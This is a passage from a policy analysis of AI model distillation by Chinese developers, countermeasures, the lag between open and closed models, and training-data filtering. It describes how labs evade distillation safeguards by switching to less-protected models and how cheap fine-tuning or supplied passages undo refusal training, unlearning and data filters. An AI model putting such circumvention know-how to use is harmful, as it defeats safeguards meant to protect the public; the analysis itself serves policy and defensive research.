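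This describes the technique correctly, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers distil its models. American developers also train on answers from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. Thinking Machines had a lawful way to do this because Moonshot had published K2.5, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict such use of their models.

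Chinese researchers have also been open about much of what they do. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said it had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Alibaba researchers described a similar use of GPT-4 in April 2025. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contained no instruction to distil American models.

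The defence doesn't cover the alleged use of fake accounts and stolen payment details. CNAS thinks some of that conduct is probably criminal under American law, whatever its purpose. A company that trained on answers it had bought openly would at most have broken a contract.

### How much of China's progress it explains

One American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in a joint report that much of China's "apparent progress" depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

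CNAS, which wants tougher measures, admits that nobody can measure the effect of distillation directly. That would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Test results are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science, which are probably the easiest skills to distil, but a company with limited resources would also choose to work on those skills first.

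CNAS argues instead that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not run such large campaigns unless they were worth the expense. They probably are, but even a modest improvement could justify them, because training on the answers costs so much less than building a large model from scratch. CNAS also points out that China has few companies selling expert-written training data, and infers that developers there may get it from American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* replies that such an industry is easy to enter and would grow if developers needed it. According to the article, the end of distillation would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with their own data.

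*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that, although answers from the best models give a student model an excellent start in learning to reason, distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese AI progress.

Ho's estimate falls between the two camps. A several-fold saving could explain much of how closely Chinese developers have followed the leaders, but it cannot explain how they became able to train very large models, run reinforcement learning on them and serve them to millions of people. The official's "main reason" claim is therefore possible but unproven, and the advisory's word "core" seems too strong for companies that also publish original research.

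The answer affects what we can conclude about export controls from Chinese progress. Anthropic argues that people wrongly take the speed of that progress as proof that chip controls have failed, when it depended in significant part on American models. It adds that distilling at scale also requires advanced chips. Reuters concluded that distillation could undercut the chip controls by giving Chinese developers another way to get the same abilities. They can both be right, in which case distillation would make the chip controls less effective but not useless. A control on weights alone would not restrict distillation.

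### Whether the countermeasures work

By September 2026 Anthropic had made its models harder to copy. Claude now summarises its reasoning, so the transcripts outsiders collect contain less of the detailed working that most helps a student model. The company also blocks requests that its software identifies as extraction attempts, bans the accounts responsible and can require customers it suspects to prove who they are.

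The agencies' advisory went further and suggested that companies quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Poor answers could harm someone using the model to check medical data or fix a bank's software.

Companies could detect more copying if they shared information, since each sees only the traffic on its own systems. CNAS says that uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law slows this sharing, and asks the government to clarify that sharing technical warning signs is lawful. An article in Just Security considers the companies' defences insufficient and calls for sanctions and additions to the Entity List. But listing a Chinese developer may not stop an American company's model from answering its questions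 if the answers are not a controlled item. CNAS therefore wants the president to use emergency economic powers to forbid American companies from serving designated firms.

Some evidence suggests that the technical measures work. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

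On 26 November, Reuters reported signs of a wider effect. Two people told it that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month, and one of them said the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation. The model was at most a few weeks late at that point, but the same person said new limits on computing could delay it into 2027. On 23 November, Zhipu had released GLM-5.4, a much smaller model, and said its design let it match models three or four times its size. If that is true, Zhipu can use better design to make up for some of the distilled data it loses.

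*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. The switch suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences had some effect. But when several companies sell the same capability, it is only as well protected as it is at the least careful of them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects the defences to improve, and argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers had a related worry, that too much distillation would leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough.

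American companies cannot prevent the distillation of open-weight models by closing accounts or hiding output probabilities, because developers can run these models on their own machines and read the full probabilities there. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to rely more on open-weight teachers, which are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT for many purposes and may be easier to learn from. Anything Moonshot learned from Claude and built into Kimi K3 is available to any developer with enough chips to run K3.

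## How soon others reach the same capability

Distillation speeds up rebuilding, but a developer that never saw an answer from Claude or GPT could still reach most of today's frontier abilities in time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation and chips keep providing more computation per dollar. A follower also knows that the capability is possible, which the pioneer did not. The last premise of the case against weight controls is that a rival finishes rebuilding a capability before it loses its importance, so the case depends heavily on how long rebuilding takes. Several organisations have estimated this, and most of their figures for 2026 fall between four and eight months.

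### Why followers catch up

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 without revealing the model's full reasoning or its training method, but anyone could see that longer reasoning improved results. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which worked in much the same way. DeepSeek had earlier research to build on. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that every major laboratory was publishing research on longer reasoning by mid-2024. After o1, those laboratories knew which of their many ideas deserved a large budget. They could also skip most of the failed ideas that a pioneer has to fund. By the paper's scoring, R1 was still some way behind o1, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

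Followers also need less computation. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148, a difference within the margin of error. Its training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh as many. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and some of the saving may have come from distillation. Even so, K2.5 used about a seventeenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the abandoned American rule on weights would have begun to apply.

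A developer can improve a model without repeating the largest part of its training. Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and on 14 August announced GLM-5.3, which showed large gains, particularly in hacking. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training run.

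### The access effect and the performance effect

Leading developers can keep an advantage even as the cost of training falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of getting more from each dollar of computing. An access effect lets more developers afford to train a model to a given level, while a performance effect lets every developer, including the richest, train a better model on its existing budget. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead while their earlier capabilities spread.

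A simplified calculation shows how the two effects fit together. Suppose a leader has r times as many chips as a follower, and both learn of new methods at the same time. Suppose also that the effective computing of each, which is the number of chips multiplied by how much a chip's work achieves, grows by a factor of G every year. The follower then reaches any given level later than the leader by

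lag in years = log r / log G

If r and G are both 10, the lag is one year. If progress speeds up and G rises to 30, the lag falls to about eight months, even though the leader still has ten times the follower's effective computing. The shorter lag matters a great deal to a government trying to deny others one dangerous use, but perhaps not much to one trying to stay ahead of a rival. If distillation lets the follower reach the same capability with a quarter of the computing, r is in effect 2.5, and with G at 10 the lag is just under five months. These growth rates are only illustrative, though the result is close to what testers have found.

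In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* gave a much-quoted estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost fell much faster than this average. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. At 13-fold a year, the cost would fall about 47-fold in 18 months.

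The estimate covers the cost of running models, not the cost of training them. The price of an answer falls when somebody trains a smaller model that does equally well, when chips improve, or when a provider accepts a thinner margin. A rival cannot work out from a falling price what it would have to spend to build the model. Lower running costs do make reinforcement learning cheaper, however, because a model makes enormous numbers of attempts at its tasks during that training.

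Running costs affect who can use a capability once it is public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lets models use up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated corporate network. AISI calculates that a full-length attempt at the developers' advertised prices costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the weakest of these models, but an attacker could run it seventy times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The necessary hardware also becomes easier to find. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

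### Lags in general ability

Epoch AI has used its index twice to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In October 2025, it took each score that both groups had reached since January 2023 and measured how much later the best open-weight model reached it. The average lag was 3.5 months (about three in Epoch's headline), with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, but the lag varied widely. By this method, open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while for part of 2024 there was no gap because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

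For its second measurement, published in May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May that year and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The gap averaged four months. It averaged six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one, rather than be statistically hard to tell apart from it. The increase from three months in the first measurement to four in the second is poor evidence that the lag grew, because Epoch averaged over scores the first time and over days the second, and four months is well inside the first estimate's interval.

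The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within the US Commerce Department, arrived at a longer lag. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It combined the results with a method from school testing, which estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every pupil at the same time. On CAISI's scale, a model with ability s attempting a task of difficulty d has

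odds of success = 10^((s − d) / 400)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50 percent chance of success, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model had matched others that were only two months old.

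CAISI belongs to the department that writes American export controls, and outsiders can't check its private tests. But it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly. It also doesn't always find such a large American lead. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

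### Lags in hacking

Testers have followed hacking more closely than any other ability, partly because defenders with early access to the best models can prepare before others catch up. AISI gives models two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short tasks that each require a specific skill, such as working out how a program functions without its source code. On these, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5 from five months earlier. In the second kind, a model has to carry out a long attack on a simulated network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was then nearly seven months old, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than an even older model that was not the best available when it was new. Overall, AISI estimates that open models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months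 for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

Lyptus Research measured the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. According to The Decoder, open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months on this measure. Lyptus also found that task length doubled every 5.7 months from 2024 onwards, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed ones could.

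Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2. In the joint British and American test of July 2026, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. AISI had already used the same network to test GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 produced no full exploits from the browser flaws in ExploitBench, but that benchmark also gives credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the browser's engine. K3 scored 32 percent on it and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent.

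The testers called these results preliminary. The way K3 was then hosted limited which tests they could run, and its overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way through. Still, even a single success there was new for a model that anyone could soon download. According to a report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published at the end of March and cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, no public model had yet completed a realistic simulated attack on a company from start to finish. Moonshot posted K3's weights four months later.

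The score of zero on full exploits was soon out of date for open models. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That is more than twice what CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2 and close to the 57.2 percent it had measured for Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic released in April only to selected users. The comparison is rough because Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) agree that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had justified holding back Mythos Preview by predicting that such abilities would spread. Epoch, which has no such stake, found in October that GLM-5.3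 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each.

Epoch also keeps a version of its index for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on this index, scores 160. GPT-5.4 from March scores 157, GPT-5.5 from April 162, and Mythos Preview 165. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases the lag in its title on comparisons with these models. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

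AISI had cautioned that its figures for GLM-5.2 could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. On that trend, closed models would have reached its level around November. GLM-5.3 got most of the way to that level in August.

### Why the figures differ

The table lists the estimates. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while the other sources compare open models with closed ones. This difference matters little because the best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese.

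| Tester and date | Ability tested | Models behind | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Open models since 2023 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Open models of early 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
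| AISI, during 2025 | Hacking | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Open models | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Much depends on the choice of tests. These are some of CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two closed models, as the percentage of tasks solved:

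| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91 | 90 | 96 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 60 | 44 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 63 | 46 | 79 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 46 | 32 | 71 |

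DeepSeek appears to have caught up with Opus 4.6 in the first two rows, but it is 14 to 17 points behind in the last three. GLM-5.3's results are similarly uneven within a single field, hacking. By Z.ai's figures, it narrowly beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on CyberGym, 84.5 percent to 83.8. On ExploitBench it lost, 54.4 to 78.0.

One explanation is that developers train with the tests in mind. Cloutier and colleagues note that this is easy with public benchmarks because developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble the real ones. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks its own estimates may therefore be too short. GLM-5.2 scored about 18 points below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which is private, but only about four points below it on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public.

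Training for the test can't be the whole explanation, because the hacking puzzles are public too and DeepSeek is far behind on them. The tests that show large gaps are also harder. When every good model gets more than 90 percent of the science questions right, those questions can no longer show which models are best. Practical work also shows a gap. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six models tasks from its own office, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones. Kimi K3 scores higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

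The estimated lag also depends on which closed model it is measured from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's general index. GPT-5 had reached 150 more than eight months earlier, which puts the lag at about eight months. But closed models did not clearly pass K2.6's level until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, and measured from then the lag is five months. Epoch's day-by-day method measures from when closed models clearly passed the open model's level. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5 measures from when a closed model first reached a similar level, which probably accounts for part of the difference between the two estimates.

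Open models' lag is shortest on the day a new one appears and grows until the next one appears. Epoch's estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 measures the lag up to mid-October. Measured up to the day Z.ai announced the model, the same scores would have given a lag of four to five months.

Cloutier and colleagues report the most dramatic trend, with open models taking half as long to catch up in each new era of AI development. They took eight and a half months in the era of reasoning models and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, when K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5. This is too little evidence to establish a regular pattern. Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly by taste, and GPT-5.2 had already scored higher than Opus 4.5 on them. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and using that figure would break the halving pattern. More importantly, the study measures the time taken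 to reach a fixed level, while the leading developers keep improving. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first era. A five-month lag has therefore grown from less than one release to about three.

### Whether the lag will last

These comparisons all leave out models that outsiders have never tested. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in the middle of February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable. Delays like these add four to seven months to the public lag if it is measured from when a developer first has a capability in private. Followers have private models too, so the actual gap between the two sides may not be that much larger. Moonshot posted K3's weights 11 days after launching the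 model, but nobody outside the company knows how long it had been using K3 before the launch.

The lead that companies hold in unreleased models may be growing. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If they did, open models would soon match the best public ones, and every index of released models would show the lag falling towards zero while the real gap grew. Other developers would also be unable to distil the newest models, though they would still learn from announcements and leaks what was possible.

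The other uncertainty is how fast the leaders are improving. That month OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict the company's own code. The testing organisation METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The data come from one company, and a lower error does not translate directly into useful abilities. But released models have also been improving faster. The top score on Epoch's general index rose nine points in eight and a half months, from 150 in August 2025 to 159 the following April. It then rose 15 points in less than seven months, reaching 174 by November, when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*.

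Faster progress shortens the lag if followers also get the new methods, and lengthens it otherwise. In the earlier calculation, a leader with ten times the follower's chips was a year ahead when effective computing grew tenfold annually. If growth rises to thirtyfold for both, the lag falls to eight months. If it rises only for the leader, the lag grows to nearly 18 months after one year and continues to widen. GLM-5.3's improvement came entirely from post-training, where followers have copied quickly. METR's finding concerns pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model most of its knowledge, and a follower cannot learn the leader's pretraining methods from a hosted model's answers.

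## Controlling training data

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, so a developer that plans to publish weights could try to keep knowledge of a dangerous subject out of them. Anyone who wanted the missing capability would have to restore it, which would add to the reconstitution cost. The developer could filter the subject out of the training data, or train on everything and then try to remove the unwanted knowledge (unlearning). It could also train the finished model to resist later changes. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if undoing it takes a lot of further training.

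### Changing a model after training

Neither unlearning nor training for resistance requires the developer to pretrain the model again. One common unlearning method trains the model until its internal activity on the unwanted subject resembles random noise, while leaving its activity on other subjects unchanged. The model then does badly on tests of the subject, but the effect is easily reversed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they fine-tuned an "unlearned" model on medical text, its errors fell steeply almost at once. The knowledge had probably stayed in the weights, like other abilities that cheap fine-tuning elicits.

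Training a model to resist change has worked little better. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen such defences. Some are designed to keep harmful fine-tuning from working, and others to make it ruin the model's general abilities. The paper tested six of them on four open-weight models, attacking each combination at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Every run left the model more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. One defence did keep harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's other abilities. But the developer has to choose a defence before release, and an attacker can then check the results and keep training for as long as it takes.

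These defences mostly protect a model's refusals, but a model that refuses a request may still contain the information needed to answer it. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning that information.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) was the most thorough early test of filtering. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AISI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model got the full dataset. For the others, software searched every document for terms common in writing about biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8 to 9 percent of all documents. A milder version passed suspicious documents from the last 50 billion tokens to a small classifier that could tell threatening material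 from ordinary biology. It removed about 5 percent of the documents in that part. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, so they first removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on both versions, and no better than chance on the second. The team saw no loss on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but cautions that removing so much text may have effects that such tests miss.

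The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times what models protected by earlier methods could withstand. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly disabled circuit-breaking, a rival safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted subjects. A company adapting a public model for innocent purposes could therefore disable circuit-breaking by accident.

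Filtering failed when the prompt included a passage with the missing information, because the filtered models could still read and reason. Circuit-breaking made up for this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. An agent with a search engine could therefore get around a filter whenever the information is online. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine, so the model would add little. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less convincing for an agent that can find and combine hundreds of papers.

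Three hundred million tokens is also a small amount, about one 1,800th of the tokens used to train the models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 in chip time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect the obstacle to be the data, since the relatively harmless documents and questions they borrowed for their tests had cost over $200,000 to produce. A dataset of real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to make, but somebody who already had one could undo the filter for about $50.

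### Stronger filters

Researchers have since found ways to make filtering more effective. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, which let them keep the harmless parts of a mixed text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one 30th. Both kinds of filtering reduced medical ability more in larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry governments are hundreds of times larger than these. Filtering also slightly reduced ability in biology, the most closely related subject.

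Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further in November with *DETER*. They filtered out medical documents and, at regular intervals during pretraining, used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much medical text a model with about a billion parameters then needed to predict such text as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it |
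| --- | --- |
| Filtering documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 150,000 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during pretraining | 2,090,000 |

The last method is twenty times as resistant as filtering documents alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But two million tokens is only about twenty books' worth of text. At the chip speed in the European Commission's example, one chip could fine-tune a model this small on that much text in less than half a minute.

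These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the tests differ. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical writing long before it can answer questions about medicine. After several times as much fine-tuning as the table shows, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered-only model.

A developer may hesitate to filter out a subject that its paying customers need. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which most of what a model learns about a sensitive subject goes into a small separate module that the developer can later delete. The developer could, for example, publish the weights without the virology module and keep the complete model for customers it trusts. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters,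 deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering out the subject from the start. The researchers tested how well the deletion resists fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, and they expect a determined adversary to recover part of the missing knowledge.

Each of these methods protects only the models that use it. Someone who wants the missing capability can start from a public model whose training data was not filtered, and the strongest such model sets the lower bound of controllability. Filtering an American model's training data would achieve little if a Chinese company published an equally good model without filtering.

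### Models that read genes and proteins

Filtering training data is already common for specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The best-known case is Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data.

In 2025 two groups tested how well excluding training data limits what a model can do. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on the kind of data the developers had excluded restored part of the missing ability. One test measured the model's uncertainty about the next letter of a viral genome it had not seen. Guessing at random among DNA's four letters would score 4, and fine-tuning lowered the model's score from 3.83 to 3.55. A version fine-tuned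 on viruses that infect only bacteria scored 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant. On a second test, predicting the effects of mutations in an unfamiliar virus, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, where chance is 0.5 and an existing specialised tool scores 0.8. Black and colleagues did not test whether the model could design anything.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that ability returned quickly for close relatives of the viruses used in fine-tuning, but barely or not at all for more distant groups. It also found that some of the supposedly missing information could be read from the original model's internal activity without fine-tuning.

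Neither group could compare Evo 2 with an identical model trained on unfiltered data. Maiwald and colleagues made this kind of comparison in October 2026 by training protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering had a larger effect in larger models. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones. For other proteins, they improved 99 percent as much. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. This excludes the work of finding the data, most of which is public.

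Lack of skill is also becoming less of an obstacle. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them, and warns that language models can help people undo it. A forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once an AI agent can do the engineering, a safeguard can do little except raise the cost of removing it. For models like these, that cost is already trivial for anyone who has the data.

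### Restricting access to data

Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to adapt them. Their results give some support to data controls, because the models needed examples from a viral family to perform well on it and did not readily generalize from other families.

The most detailed proposal is Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues' *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), which would sort newly created biological data into five levels. The vast majority would be at level 0, with no restrictions. At level 1, the data's holders would manage and record access. Higher levels would add identity checks, approval for each use and, at the top level, screening in advance. The top level would cover measurements of what makes viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than their natural forms.

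For the two highest levels, researchers would work inside secure computing facilities, bringing their own programs and taking out only results that somebody had checked. They could not take out the weights of a model trained there on the most hazardous data. This rule would control the weights of a small class of models at the place where they are trained.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent board to write the rules, which would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. Pannu (2025), a co-author of the proposal, had asked Congress in testimony the previous December to have the White House science office develop a framework for biological data controls. Such requests have had little effect so far. As of July 2026, no federal law gives the government broad authority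 over AI in biology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*.

Existing export law would be a poor substitute, because its exemptions for publications and fundamental research cover most academic biology. Funding agencies could attach conditions to their grants in the meantime, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, but private companies could still share what they produce.

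The proposal covers only new data because nobody can withdraw what is already online. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes Pannu as saying that legitimate researchers should have access, but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also emphasizes the very large datasets that laboratories will generate in the coming years. She considers it an open question whether limits on data about human pathogens would be enough or would have to extend to other biology. The scope is hard to set because, as Judd (2026) warns in a memo on American federal data, merging individually low-risk records could reveal characteristics of a pathogen that no single collection does.

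Broad limits would also hinder people working on vaccines and treatments. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) asks how the five levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but fast sharing may matter most in the weeks before then. The proposal also depends on other countries, as CoCom did, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it can work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

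### Expert tasks and synthetic data

Tasks written by specialists, and the simulated workplaces in which models practise them, are expensive to make and give a developer an advantage over its rivals, so AI companies already have reason to keep them private. Chinese developers' alleged attempts to get such tasks from Claude suggest that good ones are hard to find. BIS could perhaps control exports of such collections, since they are neither published nor meant for publication. But a control would add little to the secrecy that companies already maintain, and it would not stop a foreign developer from hiring its own experts.

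Controlling training data would matter least in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A developer can take public code, introduce a fault and reward a model for making the original tests pass again. It can also give the model mathematical problems and use a proof checker to verify its answers. Making and running these exercises requires computing power but few experts.

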